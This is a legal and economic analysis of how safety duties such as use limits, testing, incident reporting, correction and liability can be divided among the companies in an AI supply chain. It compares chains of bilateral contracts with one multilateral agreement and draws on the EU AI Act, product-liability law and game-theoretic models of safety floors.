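# Allocating Safety Duties Along the AI Supply Chain: Chains of Bilateral Contracts or One Multilateral Agreement

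## The AI supply chain and two ways to bind its members

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations that build, deliver and use an AI system. Typically one company trains a general-purpose model, another runs it on its servers, a third builds it into a product, and a fourth buys and uses the product. Each of them can make the system safer or more dangerous, so somebody has to settle who tests what, who reports an accident and who pays for the harm. The law settles part of this. Companies settle much of the rest by contract, either through a series of two-party contracts in which each company passes terms on to the next, or through one agreement that all of them join.

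The real chain is large and tangled. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They call an organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. A firm can hold more than one position, as OpenAI does by both training models and running a chatbot, and money and data sometimes flow in loops, so Cen and colleagues prefer the term "network". Their map probably covers customers least well, because the search started from 36 large model companies and public documents leave out private deals.

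### Four companies and a clinical note

This example chain is simpler than most real ones. The developer is the company that trains a general-purpose language model. A cloud host runs the model and sells access to it. An integrator, a company that builds another company's model into a product, makes software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the clinical notes. A hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the finished system to use, and its doctors check and sign the notes. Three contracts connect them: developer with host, host with integrator, and integrator with hospital.

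Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products of this sort and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The failure rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is (between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes failed under different standards), so it is a poor forecast for any particular hospital. The invented examinations are still a good test case for asking which of the four companies could have prevented the error.

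The developer can retrain the model and knows its test results and known weaknesses, but it probably does not know that someone is using the model to summarise telephone calls with patients. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that some risks are best dealt with in the model itself, since otherwise every company downstream has to build the same safeguard. They add that a developer cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once someone has connected the model to particular tools in a particular setting.

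The host sees which accounts send traffic and can cut them off. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, offers models from several developers through Amazon Bedrock. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may run automated checks for breaches of a developer's use policy, ask a customer to explain itself, and suspend access if the customer does not comply or answer. These measures are unlikely to catch a made-up examination of a rash, which breaks no obvious rule about use.

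Contracts also determine how much of this the developer sees, and the terms can change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and have people review them. For earlier models, the data had stayed with AWS. The terms had changed again by the time Bedrock offered Claude Fable 5.2. AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days, carries out the human review that Anthropic requires, and does not share the content with Anthropic. A hospital that sends patients' words through such a service would want to know which terms apply.

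The integrator can rewrite the software's instructions, switch models or add a check that blocks examination findings in telephone consultations. Adding the check takes little work, and the integrator may be the company best placed to do it, provided that somebody reports the problem. But it has only a partial view. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in the chain can add one but see only its own. An integrator may also be small. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warns that firms selling directly to customers will sometimes lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk in what they sell.

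Only the hospital sees the patient, the doctor and the finished note together. It can keep the software out of telephone clinics, give doctors more time to check notes, and decide how much of the patient's record the software receives. Fox and colleagues gave their three products no patient record. Excluding invented identities and invented dates, which a record would have prevented, lowered the failure rate from 31.3% to 24.8%. A better connection to the hospital's files might therefore have prevented roughly a fifth of the failing notes, and the rest would have needed work elsewhere. The hospital may also not know when the product has changed. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier from any of the three.

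*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single actor in such a chain has a complete picture. It gives three reasons why the company at the end may be unaware of a risk: a supplier may keep what it knows confidential, it may not have noticed the risk it created, or the risk may arise only when several companies' components interact. Contracts can do a lot about confidentiality, but when nobody has noticed a risk yet, they can do little more than require the companies to look for it together.

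Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what a company knows about its supply chain the "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, perhaps knows whom those companies deal with, and may know nothing beyond that. In the example, the developer's horizon falls at about the integrator, one step short of the hospital where the harm occurs. If one firm is both developer and host, the chain is shorter and that firm can see further along it.

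### The duties to divide

*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) lists matters that a contract for an AI system should cover, including permitted use, testing information, audit rights, incident notification, model updates and remedies. For safety purposes, most of these fall under five duties.

- Limits on use. The developer usually writes an acceptable-use policy, a list of uses that it forbids or restricts, and somebody has to make customers keep to it. AWS tells its public-sector customers to confirm that the developer's policy allows their project before they spend engineering effort on it, so here the limits reach the customer by way of the host.
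- Testing and documentation. The developer can test the model, the integrator the note-writing software, and the hospital the software in its own clinics. Each needs the previous company's results in a form it can use.
- Incident reporting. A doctor who finds a missing allergy in a note tells the hospital, and the hospital has to tell someone who can fix it. Brown stresses this upward route. Warnings also have to travel down, when the developer finds a fault before any doctor does.
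- Correction or withdrawal. Someone must repair the fault, return to an earlier version or switch the product off. Withdrawal has its own dangers if a clinic has come to depend on the software.
- Payment for harm. If a patient suffers because of the missing allergy, someone compensates the patient, and the companies then have to settle how much of that cost each of them bears.

### The bilateral chain and the multilateral agreement

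A bilateral chain is a series of two-party contracts that may pass duties from one company to the next through flow-down clauses. A flow-down clause obliges a party to put stated duties into its own contracts with the next company. The developer requires the host to impose the acceptable-use policy on its customers, the host requires the same of the integrator, and the integrator writes the policy into its contract with the hospital. Reports and claims for money go back along the chain, one contract at a time.

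Under a multilateral agreement, all members owe duties to one another. The developer, host, integrator and hospital would all sign the same text. The hospital would have to report incidents directly to the developer, and the developer would have to warn the hospital. A second hospital could join later by signing the existing terms, which is called accession.

Companies ordinarily contract in pairs, with less bargaining than the word "contract" suggests. Cobbe and colleagues describe providers of AI services who offer take-it-or-leave-it terms, reserve the right to change or withdraw the service at will, and disclaim responsibility for what happens through its use. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, commenting on their paper, replies that critics of standard terms may overlook how hard it would be to negotiate a great many separate contracts in a chain that keeps changing. That is a fair objection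 to individual bargaining, but it applies less to a shared text, which, like standard terms, spares companies from negotiating every clause afresh.

Separate contracts also have to fit together. The law firm CMS, in its *UKJT consultation*, advises companies to align warranties (promises that something is true of the product), indemnities (promises to cover another party's loss) and limits on liability throughout the AI supply chain. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because none of the four companies in the example is a party to all three contracts or has any general right to read those it is not party to.

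Some arrangements combine the two approaches. Builders in Britain commonly use industry-standard contracts, so two parties sign the same text as thousands of other pairs. AI companies could likewise use a common safety schedule in their contracts, or they could join one agreement on incident reporting and set compensation for harm bilaterally.

### Privity: why a promise may be out of reach

Privity is the rule that, in general, only the parties to a contract can enforce it or be bound by it. HSF Kramer's *Privity of contract and third parties*, a law firm's guide to the English rule, says that a contract cannot be enforced "by (or against) a third party". Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 in essence* explains that an outsider cannot sue for a benefit under the contract, even one the parties meant the outsider to have, and that the parties cannot impose a burden on an outsider.

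Suppose the developer's policy requires a doctor to check every note. Each contract in the chain repeats the requirement, and the hospital promises the integrator that its doctors will comply. A year later they have stopped. The developer has no contract with the hospital and generally cannot sue on that promise. It can complain to the host, if the host undertook to police its customers; the host can then turn to the integrator, and the integrator to the hospital. A missing clause, a low cap on damages or an insolvent company at any point stops this process. The developer could instead have the host suspend the integrator's access, but that would also cut off every other hospital that uses the software.

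The same rule hurts the hospital. If the developer promises the host a month's notice of any change to the model but gives none, the hospital cannot enforce the promise, even though its patients bear the risk.

Lawyers usually get round this in one of three ways. The parties can grant third-party rights, which are enforceable in England under the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* if the contract says so or if the term purports to benefit an outsider whom the contract identifies. The developer can grant the hospital a direct licence, a separate contract that bypasses the companies between them, much as a builder may sign a "collateral warranty" with the future tenant of an office. Or all the companies can join one multilateral agreement. Each method still needs the consent of the company that takes on the duty. If the developer and the host agree that the hospital shall check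 its notes, the hospital is not bound unless it has agreed too.

Privity limits only contracts, so a patient who has signed nothing with the developer may still have a claim against it in negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by an expert group, distinguishes responsibilities that companies assume, mainly by contract, from liability that the law imposes, mainly through tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* summarises this distinction. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final statement kept the draft's view that existing contract and tort principles will govern most cases. Public law can also bind every company in the chain regardless of their contracts. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* notes that a contract may divide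 tasks and liability but cannot change the role that the Act gives a company on the facts.

### Six questions for comparing the two forms

The first consideration is coverage, meaning whether the duty reaches every company that needs to have it. Three contracts lie between the developer and the hospital. If each has a 90% chance of containing a given clause, independently of the others, the clause reaches the hospital about 73% of the time. A multilateral agreement avoids this loss among its members but does not bind companies that stay out.

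Speed matters most when reporting incidents. If each contract gives three days for passing on a report, the developer may not learn of a dangerous fault until the ninth day. Under a common agreement, the hospital could tell everyone at once, though somebody would have to sort the serious reports from the trivial ones.

The question about incentives is whether the company that can prevent a harm has a reason to do so. Gardhouse and colleagues cite American experience in which software suppliers shifted risk management onto end users, who had little practical control over the risk. The same mistake can happen under either form, but it is easier to make in a bilateral chain because the company with the most bargaining power writes the terms.

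Enforcement depends on who can discover a breach, who has the right to act on it, and whether they choose to act. In a chain of bilateral contracts, privity generally limits that right to the two parties to each contract. A multilateral agreement can give it to every member, but each may then wait for another to take on the work and expense.

A chain of bilateral contracts is easier to agree on at the start, because the companies are signing contracts anyway and adding a clause takes little extra work. A multilateral agreement requires firms with opposed interests, some of them competitors, to accept the same terms.

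The last question is how easily the arrangement can be changed, and faster is not always better. Within months, AWS and Anthropic changed who reads customers' prompts. An agreement that needed every hospital's consent would have taken longer to change, but the hospitals would have had a say.

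## Listing the duties the law has already assigned

Before drafting safety clauses, the companies in a chain need to know which duties the law already assigns to each of them. If a contract gives the hospital a duty that the law puts on the integrator, the integrator still owes it. So for each company, a lawyer has to determine its legal role from the facts, list the duties that go with that role, and check whether they apply yet. The law fixes the content of some duties, but in other cases it only requires the companies to reach an agreement and leaves the content to them. They can negotiate anything the law doesn't cover.

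The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is a good place to start, because it assigns duties by role and has rules on what suppliers owe each other. Suppose, then, that the hospital is in an EU country.

### Providers, deployers and changes of role

The Act uses the word "provider" for two of the four companies. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The developer is therefore the provider of the model, and the integrator is the provider of the note-writing system. The hospital is the deployer, since it uses the system under its own authority. The host has no obvious title. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a study for the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats cloud companies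 as intermediary suppliers of an input. This is probably right for a host that only runs the model and sells access to it.

Most of the demanding duties concern high-risk systems. An AI system is generally high-risk if it is put to one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment or credit scoring. It is also generally high-risk if it falls under a product-safety law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Annex III does not mention clinical notes, so the software is high-risk only if it is a medical device of a class that needs outside assessment. That depends largely on what the integrator sells it to do. A program that only writes up the conversation may not be high-risk, but one that also suggests a diagnosis probably is.

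According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidance determines a system's intended purpose from its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If the supplier presents the system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, the guidance treats those uses as intended. An integrator's marketing could therefore bring it under the high-risk rules even if the product stays the same. Suppose this integrator's software does suggest diagnoses and is high-risk.

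Under Article 25(1), a company further down the chain also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of any other system so that it becomes high-risk. In an example from CMS, a firm that uses Microsoft Copilot to polish and translate CVs is a deployer, but it may become a provider if it builds a Copilot agent to score and rank the candidates. A hospital could also become a provider by setting up a general chatbot to rank emergency patients, because emergency triage is on the Annex III list.

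The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it has to help the new provider. Under the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. However, a provider that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one does not have to give any of this help. Suppliers of general-purpose systems have an obvious reason to put such a statement in their terms, and a hospital planning to adapt one of these systems should check for it first.

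### The agreement that Article 25(4) requires

Article 25(4) of the Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, judged by the "generally acknowledged state of the art". In the example, the integrator needs such an agreement with the host and, on a literal reading, with the developer too.

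The Act does not say what that information is. Schnurr proposes a list for each of the high-risk requirements. For risk management, the supplier might disclose what its product is for, which risks it has found and how it tested for them. For accuracy, it might give average performance, how performance varies between settings, and what is likely to make it worse. The integrator of the note software would want to know whether the model tends to invent examination findings when the audio contains none. After launch, the integrator needs to hear about updates, newly found weaknesses and serious incidents in other products that use the same model.

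A high-risk system must record events automatically, and its provider must keep the logs it controls, but the host may hold the records of what the model did. The integrator may have to investigate an accident with only its own logs unless the contract gives it access to the host's records.

The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things supplied, so the list now clearly covers developers. It also made breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, except that the lower figure applies to small and mid-sized firms. The new fines apply to "providers and operators". The Act defines an operator as a provider, manufacturer, deployer, importer, distributor or authorised representative, so a host that only supplies a service may not be subject to the fines even though Article 25(4) covers it.

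Suppliers that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence do not need a written agreement, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model. The Act's recitals give no specific reason for this exception, but they state elsewhere that developers of general-purpose models have a particular responsibility, because many downstream products are built on the models and the companies building those products need to understand the models. An integrator can usually read and test an open-source logging tool for itself, but it cannot learn from model weights what the developer trained on or which failures turned up in testing. Still, a developer that has posted its weights for anyone to download may not know which integrators it needs to sign agreements with.

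### What the developer owes the integrator anyway

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model, whether or not a contract says so, to prepare documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and enable them to meet their own obligations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents: the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, how the model works with other software and hardware, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and information about the training data. The developer may protect its trade secrets.

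This duty partly solves the privity problem, since the integrator is entitled to the documentation even if it bought access through a host. The integrator cannot sue the developer in contract, but Article 89 lets it complain to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. Mayer Brown notes that the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, including by fines, since 2 August 2026, and that developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

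Developers of open-source models do not have to prepare this documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. The two exemptions therefore differ. A developer that releases an ordinary general-purpose model under a qualifying open licence does not have to prepare the Article 53 documentation, but Article 25(4) still requires it to have a written agreement with the provider of any high-risk system that uses the model.

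The minimum documentation is also fairly general. Schnurr calls the template in the Commission-backed code of practice for general-purpose models a natural starting point, but expects high-risk systems to need more because the template covers every such model regardless of use. A note that the model handles medical text would be nearly useless to the hospital. The integrator needs error rates on consultations like its own, and it will have to negotiate for them or measure them itself.

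### Dates, and the missing guidance

A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The note software falls under the later date.

Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act. Council of the EU officials have explained that, until the classification rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so linked duties elsewhere in the Act apply to no one. In December 2026, therefore, no integrator is legally required to sign an Article 25(4) agreement, and no supplier can be fined for refusing one. But if an integrator's software is a medical device, the EU's Medical Devices Regulation already makes the integrator responsible, as manufacturer,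 for technical documentation and for reporting serious incidents.

If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. An integrator that builds software on someone else's model could lose this exemption through a change it did not choose, because a new model version might count as significant. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which may include a state hospital, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

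The Commission may also narrow the AI Act's rules for medical devices before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where existing product-safety law gives equal or better protection, and it may limit particular AI Act duties in those areas, including duties under Article 25. A five-year contract signed now should therefore include a clause that lets the parties renegotiate the safety schedule once the Commission has decided.

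Some deadlines moved less than others. Providers of systems that generate text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. For products already on sale in August 2026, that duty began on 2 December 2026. The law firm Covington reads the draft transparency guidelines as placing the upstream obligations on providers. CMS adds that a model developer's compliance does not excuse a company that builds a system on the model and offers it under its own name. Whether a clinical note needs marking depends on exceptions, including one for tools that only assist with editing.

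Official help with Article 25 is late. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the Commission had promised guidelines on value-chain responsibilities during 2026, and a Commission list reproduced in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* adds guidelines on substantial modification. Mayer Brown's survey of guidance at the end of July covers risk classification, general-purpose models and transparency, but not the value chain. The Omnibus confirms that the Commission must write guidelines on Article 25 but sets no deadline. Schnurr was still discussing in June what should go into the voluntary model terms that the AI Office may recommend for Article 25(4) agreements. Companies drafting agreements in December 2026 should assume that they will have neither the value-chain guidelines nor the model terms to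 work from.

Technical standards might have provided a way to measure the "state of the art", but they have been delayed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the high-risk standards, on quality management, only in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

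### The CERRE proposals

Read literally, Article 25(4) requires the integrator to sign a separate agreement with everyone whose product ends up in its system, which soon becomes unworkable. Schnurr points out that a provider cannot make an agreement with a company it cannot identify, or with one that does not know its product is in use. The problem is worst with AI agents, because they may call a search engine or another web service while running, and the connection lasts only seconds, with no agreement negotiated.

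He compares a "bilateral" arrangement, in which every supplier deals directly with the provider of the high-risk system, with a "sequential" one, which this report calls a bilateral chain. He prefers the chain because it uses existing contracts, needs fewer of them, and adapts when a supplier changes. He also finds some support for it in a recital that refers to inputs the provider itself incorporates into the system.

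His other proposals fill in the detail:

- A supplier should have Article 25(4) duties only if it has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system.
- It should be able to rule out high-risk use in its terms, unless it knew of that use and had accepted it.
- It should have to answer only requests tied to a specific legal obligation, with more owed where its product has more influence on the system's risks.
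- General information should be public. More sensitive material should pass under confidentiality agreements, and the most sensitive should go to a regulator or a trusted third party.
- Suppliers should send out some information unprompted, such as news of updates, and provide the rest on request.

The case against individual agreements with every supplier is convincing, but the direct-contract rule is harder to accept. In the example, the integrator contracts with the host, so the developer would owe the integrator no duty under Article 25(4), although the developer knows the most about the model. The host would have to obtain the information under its own contract with the developer. Schnurr concedes that the Act largely does not address that step and asks for guidance. Without such guidance, a developer could reduce its duties by selling through an intermediary. Article 53 would still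 apply, but it requires less detailed documentation.

The opt-out has a weak legal basis too. When the European Parliament and Council rewrote both paragraphs in July 2026, a month after the study, they kept an opt-out in Article 25(2) but did not add one to Article 25(4), so guidelines would have to stretch the text to allow it. Both proposals would also suit large suppliers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project, though the views are the author's own.

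Schnurr does not consider a single agreement among all the companies. His discussion of incidents comes closest to one. The Act obliges the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Schnurr finds no equivalent duty on the other companies to help with the investigation, beyond whatever Article 25(4) covers. He warns that voluntary cooperation may fail when an accident makes it necessary, and suggests that industry could set up a common incident database, as aviation has done.

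### Two sets of model clauses

Until the AI Office produces its terms, drafters can borrow existing ones. The EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI, which a Commission-supported community of public buyers updated in March 2025, come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. If a public hospital attached the full version to its purchase contract, the supplier would promise it much of what the Act will require, including risk management, documentation, logging and human oversight, and the hospital would get a right to audit. The contract can impose these duties at once, even though the Act's own requirements have been postponed.

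They are only a schedule, though, and leave liability, payment, intellectual property and governing law to the main contract, so the parties still have to settle the most contentious terms themselves. They also favour the buyer, which is reasonable when the buyer is a public authority, but a supplier that offers everyone the same terms may be reluctant to accept them.

The Society for Computers and Law, a British association of technology lawyers, has published sample AI clauses that private companies and their lawyers can choose from when negotiating a contract between a customer and a supplier. These clauses are more adaptable than the procurement clauses but less useful as a common standard, because two contracts in the same chain may adopt different versions of the same promise.

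Both sets bind only two parties, which matters more for a supply chain. An integrator that promises the hospital documentation of the model's training data may be unable to provide it. Before signing, the integrator should therefore compare the hospital's draft with its own contract with the host, and remove or soften any promise that depends on something it cannot obtain upstream.

### American state law

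US states have assigned these duties differently and less completely. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to a state office. An integrator can read what they publish, but the statute requires nothing like an Article 25(4) agreement. Colorado's 2024 statute, as first passed, came closer to the European pattern by requiring developers of high-risk systems to give deployers the documentation they need for impact assessments. The legislature postponed it in 2025 under pressure to rewrite it, so anyone drafting from the original text needs to check what has replaced it. In December 2025, the president also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. An American version of the list will leave much more to contract and will need checking more often.

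### What a contract cannot remove

The AI Act assigns roles according to what each party actually does, so the authorities can still fine the integrator even if a contract names the hospital as provider. Article 25(1) makes one exception, for a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system. The two may then allocate the obligations differently by contract. Schnurr also reads Article 25(4) as mandatory, so the parties can decide how they cooperate but cannot waive cooperation.

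The law also sets liability to injured people. The revised EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of negligence. The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable if the component caused the harm. A patient harmed because an allergy was left out could therefore claim against the integrator and, if the model was the defective part, probably against the developer, even without a contract with either. When several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can recover the whole amount from any of them.

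Under Article 15 of the Directive, no contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person, so a cap in the contract between host and integrator does not limit the patient's claim. Confidentiality clauses do not fully protect a defendant either, because a court can order it to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A court must also presume a defect when the claimant shows that the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered. Breaches of the AI Act's high-risk rules may well qualify once those rules apply.

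The Directive compensates only individuals, for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so the hospital cannot use it to recover its own business losses. It also does not cover open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The hospital is normally not a manufacturer, and its liability for careless treatment comes from national law. English law limits contracts in a similar way. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

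The companies have much more freedom to divide liability among themselves. Whoever pays the patient can generally seek a contribution from the others, and their contracts can set shares, caps and indemnities. The Directive expressly allows an integrator to waive its claim against a small or micro enterprise that supplied defective software.

For an EU hospital that uses high-risk note software first sold after the new rules apply, the duties divide as follows.

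| Duty | Who bears it by law | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | The integrator defines the intended purpose; the hospital must follow the instructions for use (from August 2028) | The developer's acceptable-use policy, who enforces it, and when the host may suspend access |
| Testing and documentation | The developer documents the model for integrators (since August 2025); the integrator tests and documents the system, and agrees in writing with its suppliers what they will provide (from August 2028) | Results for medical conversations, notice of model changes, access to logs, and whether the developer deals with the integrator directly |
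| Incident reporting | The integrator reports serious incidents to the authorities, and the hospital tells the integrator (AI Act duties from August 2028; medical-device duties already apply) | Reports to the host and developer, help with investigations, and warnings to other hospitals |
| Correction or withdrawal | The integrator corrects, disables or withdraws an unsafe system; the hospital stops using it if it presents a risk (AI Act duties from August 2028) | How fast the developer must repair the model, and how long the host keeps an earlier version available |
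| Payment for harm | The integrator is liable to the patient for a defective product, and so is the developer if the model was defective (products marketed after 9 December 2026); the hospital is liable under national law | Each company's final share, caps and indemnities between them, and insurance |

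## Deciding who should carry each remaining duty

The companies have to divide the remaining duties themselves. They could give each duty to whichever company can carry it out at the lowest cost, but a duty on one company also changes how much work the others do. Based on cost alone, the integrator would block examination findings in notes of telephone calls, and the developer would retrain a model that tends to leave out allergies. But if the integrator has promised to catch every invented finding, the developer has less reason to train the model not to invent findings.

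*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model of this reaction to show that a modest safety requirement on the integrator alone can leave the product less safe than no requirement. The work has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares such a requirement to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who could then relax their own checks.

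### One developer and one integrator

In the simplest version of the model, a developer and an integrator build one product together, and the only thing that matters about it is how safe it is. Customers pay an amount r for each unit of safety. The developer hands over a model with safety β₀, and the integrator raises this to a final level β₁. The developer gets a share δ of the revenue and the integrator gets the rest. Each pays for its own work, and the cost grows with the square of the effort, so doubling the effort costs four times as much. Their profits are:

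- Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Integrator: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The numbers c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each of them.

A regulator first announces any safety floors, which are minimum levels of safety that a company must reach. The companies then agree on δ, the developer chooses a safety level β₀, and the integrator, after seeing β₀, chooses β₁, the safety of the finished product. Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. The developer's floor applies to β₀ and the integrator's to β₁, so the developer's safety work counts towards the integrator's floor.

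The solution starts with the integrator, which moves last. Each extra unit of safety brings it (1 − δ)r but costs more than the last, so it stops after adding (1 − δ)r/2c₁ to the level it received. If the product is still below the floor, the integrator raises it to the floor unless doing so would lose it money.

The developer can predict all this and has two options worth considering. It can make its ordinary effort, δr/2c₀, or it can do as little as possible while still leaving the integrator willing to meet the floor. It picks the more profitable one. (If the developer has a floor too, it cannot go below that.)

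Suppose that r = 2, the companies split the revenue equally, and c₀ = c₁ = 1. The split stays fixed at half throughout. The results for several sets of floors are:

| Safety floors | Developer's effort | Integrator's effort | Final safety | Developer's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 on the integrator | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
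| 1.2 on the integrator | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 on the developer, 1.2 on the integrator | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1 on the developer, 2 on the integrator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A safety floor of 0.9 lowers the product's safety to 0.9 from the 1.0 the companies reached without it. Without the floor, the integrator always adds 0.5, so a developer that did nothing would end up with a product at 0.5. With the floor, the integrator has to reach 0.9 by itself if the developer does nothing. The developer then saves its whole cost of 0.25 and loses only 0.1 in revenue, so it stops working on safety. The integrator nearly doubles its effort and earns almost nothing.

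With these numbers, any integrator floor between 0.75 and 1 backfires in this way. Lower floors change nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved. The range depends on how the companies split the revenue. If the developer received only 20%, only floors between 0.9 and 1 would backfire. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor backfires in this way for every split that gives both companies a share.

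A strong floor on the integrator alone does raise safety. With the floor at 1.2, the product is as safe as with floors on both companies, but the developer takes all the profit and the integrator is barely willing to stay in the deal. A developer with enough bargaining power might well want to write that floor into its contract terms.

### Why both companies can gain from floors

Both companies earn more with floors of 0.6 and 1.2 than with no floors, because the floors make both do more safety work. Without floors, each does too little because it pays the full cost of that work but receives only half of the revenue the work brings in.

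An informal promise does not solve this. Suppose the developer and integrator agree on 0.6 and 1.2, and the developer delivers its 0.6. The integrator now earns 0.84 if it keeps its word and 0.85 if it stops at 1.1. If it stops there, the developer earns 0.74, less than it had at the start. A developer that expects this will not make the extra effort. Laufer and colleagues call the floors a "commitment device" because they let each company rely on the other's effort, and suggest this may be one reason companies sometimes ask to be regulated.

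In the June 2025 version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues extend the model by letting the companies bargain over the revenue split after they learn what the floors are, and some floors still backfire. They also add performance as a second product feature. If the companies' costs have the assumed form, backfiring then occurs whenever they would have put some effort into both safety and performance if there were no rules.

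If customers pay only for performance, safety starts at zero, so no floor can lower it. A hospital can't easily tell careful note-writing software from careless software before it buys, so the market reward for safety may be small. In that case the developer puts little effort into safety to begin with, and a floor on the integrator can't displace much of it.

### Competing integrators and negotiated fees

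A later model, in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), leads to a different answer. One developer sells to at least two competing integrators. Accidents cost only the integrators money, through fines and lost reputation. The developer first invests in safety, then negotiates a separate fee with each integrator. The integrators then add their own safety work and compete for customers.

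In this model, a low safety floor on the integrators changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety without making the developer cut its own investment. A floor on the developer does not lower total safety. Very strict floors can still do harm by making the AI model unprofitable to sell or use.

Two assumptions seem to explain most of the difference. One is how the integrator decides when to stop adding safety. In the game above, it adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives. Tsoy's integrators instead aim for a target level of safety and fill whatever gap the developer leaves. If the target is 1.0, a floor of 0.9 never makes an integrator do more than it would have done anyway, so the developer can't use the floor to get more work out of it.

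The other assumption is about when the companies set the price. With a fixed revenue share, the integrator pays for any work that the developer leaves undone. In Tsoy's model, the integrator negotiates its fee after the developer has invested, and an AI model that needs more work is worth less to the integrator. The developer therefore bears part of the cost of the work it leaves undone.

In the worked example, changing when the price is set is enough to stop the backfiring. Suppose the costs stay the same, but the integrator collects all the revenue and pays the developer a fee, negotiated after the developer has done its work, that splits the remaining gain equally. With no floor, the developer's effort is 0.5, the integrator adds 1, and final safety is 1.5. The developer earns 0.75. If the integrator faces a floor of 1.4 and the developer does nothing, the integrator has to spend 1.96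 to earn 2.8. That leaves 0.84 to share, so the developer gets 0.42, which is less than the 0.75 it earns by continuing as before.

In the same example, the developer still makes too little effort. The two companies together would earn most if each made an effort of 1. The integrator does, but the developer stops at 0.5 because half of any benefit it creates goes to the integrator in the fee negotiation. Tsoy also finds that the developer may invest too little in the larger model, because the fees do not fully pay it for the value of its safety work.

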